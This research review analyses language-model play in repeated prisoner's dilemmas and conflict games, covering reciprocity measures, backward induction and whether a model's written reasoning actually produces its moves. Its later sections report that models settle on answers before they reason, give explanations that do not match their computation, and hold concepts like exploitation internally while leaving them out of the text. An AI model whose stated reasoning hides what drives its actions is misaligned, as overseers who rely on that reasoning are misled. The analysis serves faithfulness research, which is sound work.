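| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 64.4 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
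| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 took only the first step of backward induction. With a second step, their cooperation would have collapsed in round 9 as well. Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to the equilibrium of Kreps and his co-authors, in which players build a reputation and exploit it at the end. Gemini's play was also sensible, because every model in the table except GPT-5 Nano faced fixed programs. Many of these reciprocated cooperation, and the best plan against those is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. The experiment therefore can't show whether Gemini would reason further back against an opponent that did the same.

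Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did not take even the first step of backward induction. Affonso notes that they cited fairness and mutual benefit when explaining their choices in the last round. He suggests that they may value cooperation for its own sake, but cannot rule out that they don't apply backward induction to such choices. Each of the five larger models played only 61 to 90 of these games, enough to distinguish a rate of 57 per cent from zero but not to rank the Claude models precisely.

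Sonnet went to war in all 20 of Chupilkin's games with a known end, but a known end did not always lead Sonnet models to defect. Two versions that Affonso tested still cooperated in 32 and 59 per cent of last rounds, though Chupilkin does not say which version he used. Several features of Chupilkin's game could also explain the difference, including the word "attack", the rule that an attack ends play and the pairing of each agent with a copy of itself.

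Comparing players' choices with backward induction makes sense only if the players know when the game ends. The first release of the benchmark behind *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* scored cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against backward induction, which predicts defection in every round. Cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent throughout. Every game had a fixed length of 15 rounds, but the prompts gave only the current round number and no information about when the game would end. The corrected version withdraws the comparison because players who don't know which round is last can't reason backward from it, so their cooperation was not a mistake.

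The same data also contained a false unravelling of cooperation. In the original records, cooperation fell to 76 per cent as the game went on, mostly because the software recorded empty answers as defections by default. One reasoning model, Kimi K2, gave 1,498 empty answers in 1,920 moves.

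## Reciprocity: answering the other side in kind

A player who reciprocates answers restraint with restraint and attack with attack. This choice depends on what has already happened, whereas preemption and backward induction both depend on what the player expects to happen.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the idea famous with a 1980 tournament in which people submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The winner, tit-for-tat, was one of the simplest entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod argued that it succeeded because it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives quickly and is easy for the other side to understand. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes harsher and milder strategies, such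 as grim, which defects forever after a single defection by the other side, and generous tit-for-tat, which lets some defections go unpunished.

Robert Keohane, in *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986), distinguished specific from diffuse reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of roughly equal value in a definite order, as when two states match each other's tariff cuts. In diffuse reciprocity, a state meets a group's standards and trusts that the group will treat it well over time, without tracking what it gives to and gets from each member. Tit-for-tat is specific reciprocity, and most experiments with language models test only that form.

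To call an agent reciprocal, a researcher needs to see it treat a partner that defects differently from one that cooperates. Mutual cooperation is not enough evidence, because an agent that always cooperates will also get along with a reciprocator, as will one that starts by cooperating and then repeats its own last move. An agent's stated reasons are not enough either. In one of Chupilkin's games, GPT-5 Mini noted that both sides had cooperated in round 1 and decided to repeat its message to "sustain reciprocity", but an agent that would have cooperated whatever the other side had done could have written the same thing.

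### A game in which nobody can answer an attack

Chupilkin's game doesn't allow that comparison, because the first attack ends the game, so no agent ever chooses a move after being attacked. Whenever a game reaches round 2, both sides have held back in round 1. Tit-for-tat, grim, unconditional restraint and repeating one's own last move would all then produce restraint again. The peaceful games, 28 in the baseline and 46 with messages, are therefore equally consistent with all four strategies.

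Chupilkin nevertheless concludes that communication reduces conflict "by enabling signaling and reciprocity". The timing of the wars contradicts this. Nearly all of them began in round 1, before anyone could read a message (51 of 52 in the baseline and 33 of 34 with messages). The whole difference of 18 wars between the two conditions therefore arose in that round. Only one war began later in each condition, out of 29 games that were still peaceful in the baseline and 47 with messages.

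In one Gemini game that Chupilkin quotes, one agent argued publicly that both sides would gain from lasting peace, while its opponent called attack "the most robust strategy" for round 1. Neither agent could have read the other's message before choosing, so the opponent was not responding to the argument for peace.

Something other than a received signal must have reduced the wars, and knowing that a channel exists could be enough. An agent that expects to be able to talk from round 2 may think peace will be easier to maintain, so it would have more to lose by attacking immediately. It may also expect the other side to reason the same way and so pose less of a threat. Holding back would then be a sensible strategic response, but to what the agent expects rather than to anything the other side had done.

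Writing a message may also have affected the writer's own behavior. GPT-5 Mini often announced that it would do nothing that period and asked the other agent to do the same. A model that plans such a pledge in its hidden reasoning may then choose the move that matches it. The baseline prompt also asked for a message, without explaining who would read it, so the request alone can't explain the difference, but knowing that the message would be public might.

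The description of a public channel may simply have led the models to reproduce a pattern from texts in which people talk and then cooperate. Or the program may have shown one agent's message to the other too early, which readers can check once Chupilkin releases the code.

An experimenter could separate most of these explanations by changing what the channel can do. In one version, the experimenter would tell the agents about a public log that records only the round number. If wars fell just as much, the wording would be responsible. In a second version, the agents would learn of a real channel that opens in round 6, so they could still expect to talk but would not need to write a pledge in round 1. In a third, the messages would arrive before the first move, so they could work as signals.

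Anwar and Georgalos had people chat with GPT-5.2 before the first round. The people's cooperation rose from 49 per cent without chat to 84 per cent with it. GPT-5.2 could hardly cooperate more, since it opened with cooperation in at least 98 per cent of games even without chat.

### Separating the partner's move from one's own

When play continues after a defection, researchers can measure reciprocity directly. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, start from the four ways in which a round can turn out and count how often an agent cooperates after each. Suppose the rates are these:

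| What happened in the last round | Rate of cooperation in the next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.9 |
| The agent cooperated, its partner defected | 0.6 |
| The agent defected, its partner cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0.1 |

Reciprocity is the difference in the agent's cooperation rate between rounds after its partner cooperated and rounds after its partner defected. The agent cooperates at an average rate of 0.70 after its partner cooperated (the mean of 0.9 and 0.5) and 0.35 after its partner defected (the mean of 0.6 and 0.1), so its reciprocity is 0.35. Persistence is the same calculation for the agent's own last move. The averages are 0.75 after it cooperated and 0.30 after it defected, so its persistence is 0.45. This agent responds to its partner's last move, but its own last move affects its cooperation rate more.

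Han and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of comparing only the two middle rows. The gap between those rows always equals persistence minus reciprocity, so an agent that rewards cooperation can look as if it does the opposite of tit-for-tat when its persistence exceeds its reciprocity. Here the agent cooperates more often after its partner exploited it (0.6) than after it exploited its partner (0.5).

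A third quantity, called matching, shows whether the agent cooperates more after both sides made the same move than after they made different ones. It picks out the strategy win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. The textbook strategies have these values:

| Strategy | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
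| Repeat own last move | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always cooperate, or always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grim | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, which follows from the definitions, Grim scores as high on persistence as on reciprocity, even though it reacts very strongly to a partner's defection. This is because its own past defections were triggered by the partner's. High persistence therefore doesn't prove that an agent ignores its partner, since the agent may still be using an estimate of the partner that it formed some rounds ago. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* tracks such estimates by reading a model's internal representation of its opponent's strategy after each sentence of reasoning.

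Han and colleagues ran 10,000 ten-round games in which each of five models played against a copy of itself. Both sides saw the full history and knew which round was last. The table shows the results.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 |

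Persistence was higher than reciprocity in every model, though only narrowly in Claude. Four models reciprocated to some extent, cooperating 14 to 24 percentage points more often after their partner had cooperated. Qwen cooperated slightly less often after its partner had cooperated. With so many games, the margins of error are only one or two points.

The persistence figures probably overstate how much the agents' own last moves influenced them, because the analysis combined agents whose prompts said "You are cooperative" with agents whose prompts said "You are selfish". Qwen's agents cooperated 7 per cent of the time when told they were cooperative and 80 per cent when told they were selfish. Han and colleagues think the most likely reason for this reversal is that the prompt describes a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect may be one who helps the police.

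Whatever its cause, a split like this creates persistence by itself. Suppose every Qwen agent ignored the history and cooperated at random, at the average rate for agents with its description. An agent that had just cooperated would then most likely be a "selfish" one, and so would probably cooperate again. This would produce persistence of about 0.54, out of the 0.75 that Han and colleagues found. The same calculation gives about 0.04 for Claude, whose two groups differed by only about 20 percentage points.

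In a cleaner experiment, the experimenter would invent the history of play, since the prompt is the model's only record of it, and choose the partner's last move at random while keeping everything else the same. If the agent cooperates less often when that move is a defection, the defection must be the reason. Varying the agent's own last move in the same way would measure persistence. This method would also fill the gap in Chupilkin's design, provided the rules let play continue after an attack.

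The size of the payoffs in the prompt would also need checking. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by the same constant, from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes only the units, so cooperation should have stayed the same, but Grok's cooperation rate varied between 27 and 91 per cent. The other four models' rates varied by 8 to 24 percentage points, in different directions. An estimate of reciprocity from one set of payoffs may therefore not hold for another.

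### Generous and extortionate partners

When a model plays a copy of itself, researchers don't control how its partner behaves. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) instead used programmed partners from a 2014 experiment with people. The generous programs start by cooperating and continue as long as the agent does. The extortionate ones reward cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile, while keeping most of the gains. The harshest extortionate program cooperates 69 per cent of the time after both sides cooperated, 54 per cent after it defected while the agent cooperated, and never after the agent defected.

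Each game lasted 30 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Jung and colleagues compared how often each model cooperated with generous and with extortionate partners. They also measured how much less often each model cooperated after its partner exploited it than after both had cooperated. The model has just cooperated in both cases, so if it were simply repeating its last move, there would be no difference.

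| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after being exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Qwen3-8B retaliated almost every time. Llama cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason adapt to their partners, while ordinary models comply passively. The table only partly supports this, because Olmo also reasons before answering and barely distinguished between partners. All five models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

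Passive compliance also scores better than retaliation here. An agent that always cooperates with the harshest extortionist program averages about 1.9 points a round, while the program averages 3.7. If the agent always defects, both get 1. Retaliation therefore cuts the agent's score almost in half, even though the agent was instructed to maximise it. People retaliate against extortion anyway, so a model that does the same resembles them, but the payoffs don't explain why it retaliates.

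Qwen3-8B's reasoning suggests a different explanation. In the passages that Jung and colleagues quote, the model treated its partner's chance of cooperating as a fixed number *p*. Cooperation then had an expected payoff of 3*p* and defection 4*p* + 1, so defection was better for every value of *p*. This is the dominance argument for a single round, and it leaves out any effect of the current choice on the partner's next move.

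Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, a reminder that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total over the game. The gap between generous and extortionate partners grew from 0.53 to 0.80. The drop after being exploited stayed at about 0.9, so the model retaliated about as strongly as before but sustained cooperation better with generous partners. The reminder had no clear effect on Llama.

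The study also tested something closer to diffuse reciprocity. Models played a single round with a stranger who had a public score based on past cooperation. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the other models 37 points more often. When the prompt said that the model's own choice would go on its public record, cooperation rose by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 points among the others. The models rewarded good behaviour towards others, as diffuse reciprocity requires. A single round can't show whether they would keep meeting a group's standards if nobody repaid them soon.

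A model's cooperative language was a poor guide to how strongly it reciprocated. In a separate part of the study, where five copies of a model played one another, Gemma used more than five cooperative words, such as "trust" and "mutual", for every word about defection or betrayal, while Qwen3-8B used about one. Yet Qwen3-8B was the strongest reciprocator with the programmed partners, and Gemma hardly distinguished between them.

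### Estimating which strategy an agent plays

Earlier models differed widely in how they responded to defection. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that in ten-round games, once its partner had defected, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner went back to cooperating. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated as long as their opponents defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate.

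Strategy frequency estimation, a standard method in economics, uses such observations to estimate how common each strategy is. The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them, with a small chance of error in every round. The method then finds the mix of strategies and the error rate that make the recorded choices most likely.

Suppose that over five rounds an agent's partner defects only in round 2 and the agent defects only in round 3. Tit-for-tat predicts all five of the agent's moves. Constant cooperation predicts four, and grim predicts three because it would have kept defecting in rounds 4 and 5. With a slip rate of 10 per cent, the agent's moves have a probability of 0.59 under tit-for-tat, 0.066 under constant cooperation and 0.007 under grim, so tit-for-tat is clearly the best explanation. But if neither side had ever defected, the agent's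 moves would have a probability of 0.59 under all three strategies, and no statistical method could choose between them.

Anwar and Georgalos applied this method to people and to GPT-5.2. After each round of their games, there was an 80 per cent chance of another. The table shows the estimated percentage of players using each strategy. Players using the strategy in the last row punish a defection for two rounds and then forgive it.

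| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | People facing GPT-5.2, no chat | People facing GPT-5.2, chat every round | People facing people, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 40 | 6 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 6 | 40 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 90 | 9 | 0 | 40 |
| Grim | 8 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0 | 5 | 21 | 8 |
| Two-round punishment | 2 | 0 | 21 | 5 |

The first column is the best evidence of reciprocity in a recent commercial model. Without chat, nearly half of all rounds came after a defection, so there were many rounds in which the strategies could predict different moves. When people played GPT-5.2 with chat, fewer than one round in six came after a defection. The estimate that 40 per cent of those people cooperated unconditionally is less certain, because many of them may never have had a reason to retaliate.

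When a person defected in a game without chat, GPT-5.2 punished for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about six cases out of ten it kept punishing until the game ended. Anwar and Georgalos compare this to GPT-4's unforgiving play. Tit-for-tat explains the behaviour at least as well, since that strategy also defects to the end against a partner who never stops defecting. About 40 per cent of the people in these games were such partners. The low estimate for the grim strategy also supports the tit-for-tat explanation.

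Attempts to identify strategies from games between copies of one model have been less successful. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on artificial examples of four textbook strategies, then used the best classifier to infer the "intentions" behind models' moves. Such a classifier can describe play only in terms of the strategies it has learned. Han and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, later checked whether the sequences of moves their classifier labelled fit the strategies exactly. Of the 2,277 sequences labelled tit-for-tat, 95 per cent did not exactly fit any of the four strategies, so Han and colleagues treat the labels only as resemblances.

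Models may reciprocate more consistently when they set out a strategy in advance than when they choose round by round. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested complete strategies that four models had generated with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies always cooperated with each other, but cooperated with its aggressive ones 3 per cent of the time. For Claude 4.6, the figures were 99 and 30 per cent. Whenever a cooperative strategy met an aggressive one, both cooperated at almost exactly the same rate, as they would if one were copying the other.

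These differences are much larger than the 14 to 24 points that Han and colleagues found in round-by-round play, but the models and measures differed. A researcher could easily make a direct comparison by having one model write down its strategy, letting it play the same partner one round at a time, and counting how often it departs from what it wrote.

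## Whether the stated reasoning produces the choice

Chupilkin describes his agents' private reasoning as arguments that they make to themselves "before acting", but he prompts them to give the action before the reasoning. The explanation therefore cannot have produced the move, though it may still show something about fit, the first of the four steps towards human-like reasoning.

An agent's earlier reasoning could still affect its later moves, because its prompt includes that reasoning from round 2 onward. But 203 of the 231 wars across the four conditions began in round 1, when the agents had no earlier reasoning to read. Earlier reasoning had more opportunity to support peace, since a Sonnet agent that reached round 10 had nine of its own explanations for restraint in its prompt.

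Some of the models may also have reasoned in a hidden channel before writing anything visible. If so, reasoning did come before each attack, but Chupilkin's logs do not contain it, so nobody can check whether the visible explanations summarise it accurately.

*Thinking Out of Order* (2026) compares ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with masked diffusion models, which fill in a passage over several steps and in any order. When the prompt requires the answer first, an ordinary model has to generate it before writing any reasoning. A diffusion model can fill in the reasoning first and still place the answer at the top.

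### Explanations learned from people

A model can give a fluent, correct explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. In work published in 2025, Anthropic researchers traced Claude's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel processes, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out the last digit exactly, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method schools teach, in which you add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry the 1.

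Claude's training text contains many human explanations of addition, so it could learn to write one. But it had to develop its own method of computing sums, and nothing forced the explanation to match that method. Strategic explanations could arise in the same way. A model might write that it struck first because it feared an attack, regardless of what computation produced the choice.

The example shows only that this can happen. Claude also gave the sum without writing out any working. If it had first written the digits and the carried 1, it could have used them to reach the answer.

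The obvious remedy is to ask for the reasoning first, as Payne did in his nuclear crisis simulations, but this has some drawbacks. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning first with answering first in models that answer questions about images. They found that only larger models could reliably give their reasoning first, and that models made fewer formatting errors when they answered first.

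Asking a model for an explanation can also change its choice. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, conversational models chose differently when they had to explain themselves, and longer explanations often made their choices less rational. Four of the seven reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, hardly changed their choices.

An experimenter could run Chupilkin's games with the models writing their reasoning before the move, and again with the reasoning after it. If the attack rate changed when the reasoning came first, writing the reasons would have affected the move. An unchanged rate would be harder to interpret, because the models might have reasoned in a hidden channel both times.

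### The case that reasons drive moves

Payne and Alloui-Cros make the strongest case that models' written reasoning produces their moves. Six of their seven tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Strategies that scored well became more common from one phase to the next, and those that scored badly disappeared. Before each move, the models were given their history against the current opponent and asked to write out their reasoning.

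The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini responded to the short horizon as a player should in theory, but GPT-4o mini cooperated even more and died out. Their rationales differed in a similar way. In a coded sample from the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 rationales and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10.

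Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that a model's stated rationale helps produce its move. They argue that because the model writes the rationale and the move as one continuous text, the rationale constrains the move that follows. They also found that the content of the rationales correlated with how the models played. For example, both models cooperated less often when they wrote about their opponent's likely strategy. In their view, a model that merely justified its moves afterwards would have no need to change its style of justification so predictably.

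The first argument shows only that the rationale could have shaped the move, though even that is more than Chupilkin's design allows.

### A common cause

The correlations could also arise if the horizon or the history, both of which are in the prompt, influenced the rationale and the move separately. For example, reading "75 per cent" might lead an agent both to defect and to mention the figure, without the mention affecting its choice.

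Gemini's play in the 75 per cent tournament can't separate the two explanations, because it almost always defected, whatever topics its rationale covered. In the coded sample, it cooperated once in the 146 cases where it mentioned the horizon and never in the two where it did not. Grouped by whether it wrote about its opponent's strategy, the same sample shows one cooperation in the 44 cases where it did and none in the 103 where it did not.

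The link between writing about the opponent and cooperating less may come largely from the first round of each match, when an agent has no past moves to interpret and cooperative agents usually cooperate. In the next table, the first column of percentages follows from match length, and the others come from the published counts.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Decisions expected in round 1 | Gemini rationales with no theory of the opponent | OpenAI rationales with no theory of the opponent |
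|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| 25% | 25% | 19% | 14% |
| 75% | 75% | 70% | 91% (10 of 11) |

The shares rise together, as they would if most of the rationales without a theory of the opponent came from opening moves. The OpenAI models cooperated in all 105 sampled cases where their rationale had no such theory, which is also consistent with this explanation. Payne and Alloui-Cros could test it by leaving out the first round.

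The labels are also less certain than the headline agreement of 0.79 suggests. Agreement was 0.75 on mentions of the horizon and 0.60 on theories about the opponent. One coding model applied the second label only to explicit hypotheses about the opponent, while the other applied it to any reaction to the opponent's past moves.

One of Payne and Alloui-Cros's comparisons excludes opening moves. After an opponent had defected, the OpenAI models retaliated 76 per cent of the time if they wrote about the opponent's strategy, and never in the roughly 23 cases where they did not. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this compelling evidence that thinking about the opponent matters. But a rationale for retaliation almost has to mention what the opponent did, so we would expect this pattern whether the model decides before writing or while writing.

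### What the mistakes show

Mistakes in the reasoning are better evidence, because what the model wrote then differs from what the prompt contains. In one match, an OpenAI model wrote that both sides had cooperated in all four rounds so far, and it decided to cooperate again. Its opponent, a random player, had defected in the previous round. Payne and Alloui-Cros reason that the model would more likely have defected if it had decided from the true history and then made up a rationale.

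This case is weak evidence on its own. In the tournament with a 25 per cent chance of ending, GPT-4o mini cooperated about 18 per cent of the time after an opponent had exploited it, so a cooperative reply to a defection needs no special explanation. The model could also have been likely to cooperate from the start and then produced a wrong description of the history to match.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a model can settle on an answer before it writes its reasoning. The researchers could read a model's final answer from its activations before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations along the direction they had used to read the answer, the model changed its answer. After they pushed it towards a wrong answer, its written reasoning sometimes used false premises that supported the answer and sometimes used true premises that didn't support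 it. So even when a model writes its reasoning first, that reasoning may not determine its answer.

Gemini's miscalculation of a match's length is a better case than the misread history. The rationale gives an expected length of four rounds for a match that was likely to end after one. This error is in the first sentence, before any argument for cooperation. Gemini also cooperated very rarely in that tournament, in about 30 of some 1,380 moves.

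All of those 30 or so moves came in the first round of a match, because Gemini never cooperated later. The history is empty in the first round, so Gemini received the same prompt every time and only the randomly sampled text differed between runs. If the rationales with the four-round error end in cooperation much more often than the rest, the prompt can't explain the difference, and the text must have influenced the move.

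Payne and Alloui-Cros have published their data, so anyone can count how often the error appears before cooperation and before defection. Even a clear result would leave some doubt about which words in the rationale affected the choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason in a hidden channel, so the error may have arisen there before it appeared in the rationale.

Researchers could test this directly by starting new rationales with the sentence that contains the four-round error and letting Gemini continue. If cooperation rose from 2 per cent to, say, 50 per cent, the written estimate would have caused most of those moves. The same experiment would be more useful on a current model, since all five models in the tournaments are old and most are small.

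### From reasons to decision to action

An agent's written reasoning could fail to determine its move in two ways. The agent's conclusion may not follow from its reasons, or it may state a conclusion and then do something else. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measures these failures separately in Texas Hold'em poker.

Poker suits this purpose because a simple rule connects the reasons to the decision. Suppose the pot holds 50 chips and a player must pay 10 to call, which means staying in without raising. The pot odds are the player's payment divided by the resulting pot, or 10/60 = 0.167. Calling gains chips on average if the player's chance of winning is higher than that. Wang prompted the agents to fold if their chance of winning was below the pot odds, to raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise to call.

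Agents that stated their decision on a labelled line before acting almost always followed it. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This consistency is easy to achieve, since the model only has to repeat a word it has just written.

Wang also tried to find the stated decision by searching the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise". This search gave an apparent contradiction rate of 26 per cent for Haiku and 22 per cent for Gemini, but it often picked out an option the model had mentioned and rejected. Chupilkin's phrase rules may produce similar errors.

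The models were less reliable at following their reasons to a decision. Wang had Haiku and DeepSeek write down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule and the decision. Haiku broke its own stated rule in 11.3 per cent of cases and DeepSeek in 3.1 per cent. In one example, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, which justified a raise by a wide margin, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

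Cases where a model's decision conflicts with its own estimates are more informative than cases where they agree. If a raise in poker is the better move according to the model's estimates but the model calls, something other than the estimates determined the decision. When they agree, the estimates may have produced the decision, or the model may have chosen estimates to suit a decision it already favoured.

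Of Haiku's 218 breaches, 99.5 per cent were on the cautious side, so poor arithmetic can't explain them. A general preference for caution seems to have overridden the rule. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no qualifications, breaches fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions, and nearly all the remaining ones were still cautious.

Wang attributes the breaches partly to hedging language, but the experiment doesn't quite show that, because the new instruction also told Haiku that it must raise whenever the numbers supported raising. In the example above, the remark about marginal strength comes after the decision, so it may justify the decision rather than explain what caused it.

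Faithfulness may also depend on how hard the decision is. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had poker agents explain each action before taking it, then compared the explanations with the actions and with facts such as the pot odds. Before the shared cards appeared, when the players had less to consider, most explanations agreed with both. In later stages, more explanations contained contradictions or left out relevant beliefs. Even when an explanation agrees with the action, that doesn't prove it led to the action.

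A study of preemption could use Wang's method. The agent would state how likely it thinks an attack is, the level of risk at which a first strike becomes the better choice, and its decision. Decisions that contradict the agent's stated threshold would then reveal any standing preference, as they did for Haiku. It is hard to guess which way a cautious model would lean, because in a security dilemma both striking first and holding back can look like the safe option.

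### Following a belief through the text

Researchers with access to a model's internals can see how its intended move changes as it writes. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* did this for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies. After every sentence of reasoning, the researchers interrupted the model, asked which strategy it was facing and which move it would make, and recorded the probability of each possible answer.

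The intended move changed a great deal between the start and end of the reasoning. The figures below are calculated from the reported chances of making the best move.

| Opponent | Chance of defecting before any reasoning | After all the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 34% | 94% |
| Plays at random | 32% | 87% |
| Tit-for-tat | 29% | 65% |

This is strong evidence against the idea that the model was only justifying a choice it had already made, because it would usually have cooperated if it had answered at once.

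The table also shows that defection became much more likely against all four opponents, including tit-for-tat, against which cooperation was the best reply. The reasoning text clearly affected the choice and partly fitted it to the opponent, but part of its effect was a general push towards defection that had little to do with the opponent.

The researchers then deleted single sentences and measured how much the model's predictions for the later sentences changed. In one game, the opponent always cooperated. Deleting the sentence where the model first noted this pattern changed its predictions for the later passage where it concluded what the opponent's strategy was. Once the model was sure of the strategy, it turned to defection in as few as five more sentences. The deletions show that later parts of the reasoning depended on earlier ones, but they do not directly measure how a sentence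 affected the final move.

Beliefs also settled before moves did. The model's belief about its opponent typically settled 29 per cent of the way through the text when the opponent always defected, and 88 per cent of the way through when it played tit-for-tat. The intended move settled at 98 per cent. For every opponent, changes in belief predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse. We would expect this if the belief guides the move, but a third influence that affected the belief before the move would produce the same pattern.

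These results contrast with the early commitment reported in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can answer some questions at once but has to go through up to ten rounds of play to identify an opponent. If so, reasoning is more likely to matter in a long crisis with a complicated record than in the opening round of Chupilkin's game, where there is no earlier play to review.

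### Moves made without written reasoning

Sobotka and colleagues studied repeated games in which the prompt told the model to answer straight away with a single letter. They found a large gap between the models' beliefs and their actions. The researchers read each model's estimate of its opponent's strategy from its activations, then calculated the best reply to that estimate. In about 95 per cent of games, this reply would have earned more than the model's own play.

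Llama 3.1 70B covered about a third of the distance between random play and the best possible result. It would have covered nearly all of it by acting on its own internal estimate. The shortfall was partly due to a preference for the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. They still preferred A when the researchers changed which option came first.

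If an experimenter later asked such a model to explain its choice, it would probably describe the payoffs, perhaps correctly, rather than cite the letter.

Writing out its reasoning may help a model act on its beliefs. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, where the model wrote at length, its beliefs and moves were linked in most of the games. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive. Sobotka and colleagues also found that adding a model's estimate to the prompt did not reliably improve its payoffs. Newer models may have less trouble acting on their beliefs. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action nearly disappeared in games with two possible moves but returned in games with three.

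### What the text leaves out

Stated reasoning that affects a move may still omit other factors that affected it. Training can make this worse, because penalizing what a model writes can teach it to leave out something it still does.

In strategic games, the best evidence that stated reasoning leaves things out comes from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a model's activations which words it is likely to produce, whether or not it writes them. They grouped the most frequent words into families and counted the rounds in which a family appeared in the activations but never in the text.

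| Family of words | Present internally but never written |
|---|---|
| Being a victim ("vulnerable", "sucker", "naive") | 97% |
| Exploitation | 74% |
| Punishment and retaliation | 71% |
| Risk and betrayal | 47% |
| Reciprocity ("mirror", "mutual", "forgive") | 2% |

In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in the readings 605 tokens before the model wrote it. If other models behave similarly, a researcher who counted phrases would find nearly all the talk of reciprocity but miss most of the concern about exploitation. They could then conclude that an agent was thinking only about cooperation when the danger of exploitation was also affecting its move.

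The readings don't provide enough support for that conclusion. The method lists the 20 most likely words at every position, so a word can appear without having much influence. "Sucker" is also the standard name for the worst payoff in a prisoner's dilemma, so the word may appear because the model recognises the game, even if it represents nothing like fear. The readings did vary sensibly in some respects. For example, words about punishment appeared more often against opponents that could retaliate than against those that always made the same move.

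The researchers did not test whether these unwritten concepts affected the model's moves. To test this, they suggest removing a family of concepts from the activations at the point where the model settles on a belief. A similar test for preemption would use a game where an agent often strikes first, and remove the concepts of exploitation and vulnerability just before it chooses. If the agent then struck first less often, those concepts would have contributed to the attacks, even in games where it never wrote about them.

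## Nuclear crisis simulations and the influence of the scenario

When a model reasons like a strategist in a nuclear crisis simulation, its strategy may have come from the scenario. The scenario includes leaders with personalities, warnings from intelligence agencies and descriptions of what defeat would mean, whereas a two-move game contains little text that could supply a model's reasons.

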